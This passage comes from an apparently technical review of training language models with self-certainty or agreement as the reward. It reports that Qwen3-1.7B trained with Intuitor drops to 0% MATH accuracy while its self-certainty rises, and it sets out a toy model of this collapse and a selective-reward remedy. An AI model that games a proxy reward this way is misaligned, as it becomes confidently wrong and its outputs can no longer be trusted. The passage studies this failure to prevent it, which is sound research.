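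Training with agreement as the reward remained stable on 128 problems or fewer, but not on 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also links collapse to the number of training problems, but finds that more problems need not cause collapse when what the model learns on one carries over to others.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure of self-certainty. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, its accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4% at step 30 to 0% at step 80, while its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. Accuracy still fell from 75.9% to 6.1% when they rewarded only the two most certain answers in each group of eight.

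Lu and colleagues also build a small model in which this must happen. Its first token is B, C or W, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and only C is correct. The model predicts the second token with the least certainty after B and the most after W. Training on self-certainty first moves probability from B to C, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 19% to about 52%. It then moves probability from C to W, and the chance of a correct answer falls to zero while self-certainty grows without limit.

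How soon a real model collapses depends partly on the settings. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes through the data, and its accuracy stayed near its peak, but Qwen2.5-7B got worse until they lowered the learning rate. He and colleagues tuned several settings and found that nearly all of them only delayed the decline.

These failures show that KL(U‖p) can stop tracking correctness when a model is trained to raise it. They are not evidence against using the score on a model that was not trained this way. Outlier Exposure also trains on H(U;p), but it lowers the score on known outliers while labelled examples keep the classifier accurate. Intuitor raises the score on the model's own answers, with no labels to correct the model when it is confidently wrong.

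Using self-certainty more selectively can preserve more of the gain. Lu and colleagues sort each answer's token scores from highest to lowest and average them within each of ten windows. One answer beats another if it scores higher in at least eight windows. They reward an answer only if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers in its group. At the end of training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3% across 12 benchmarks with this method, compared with 43.5% for Intuitor at its best checkpoint and 39.2% before training.
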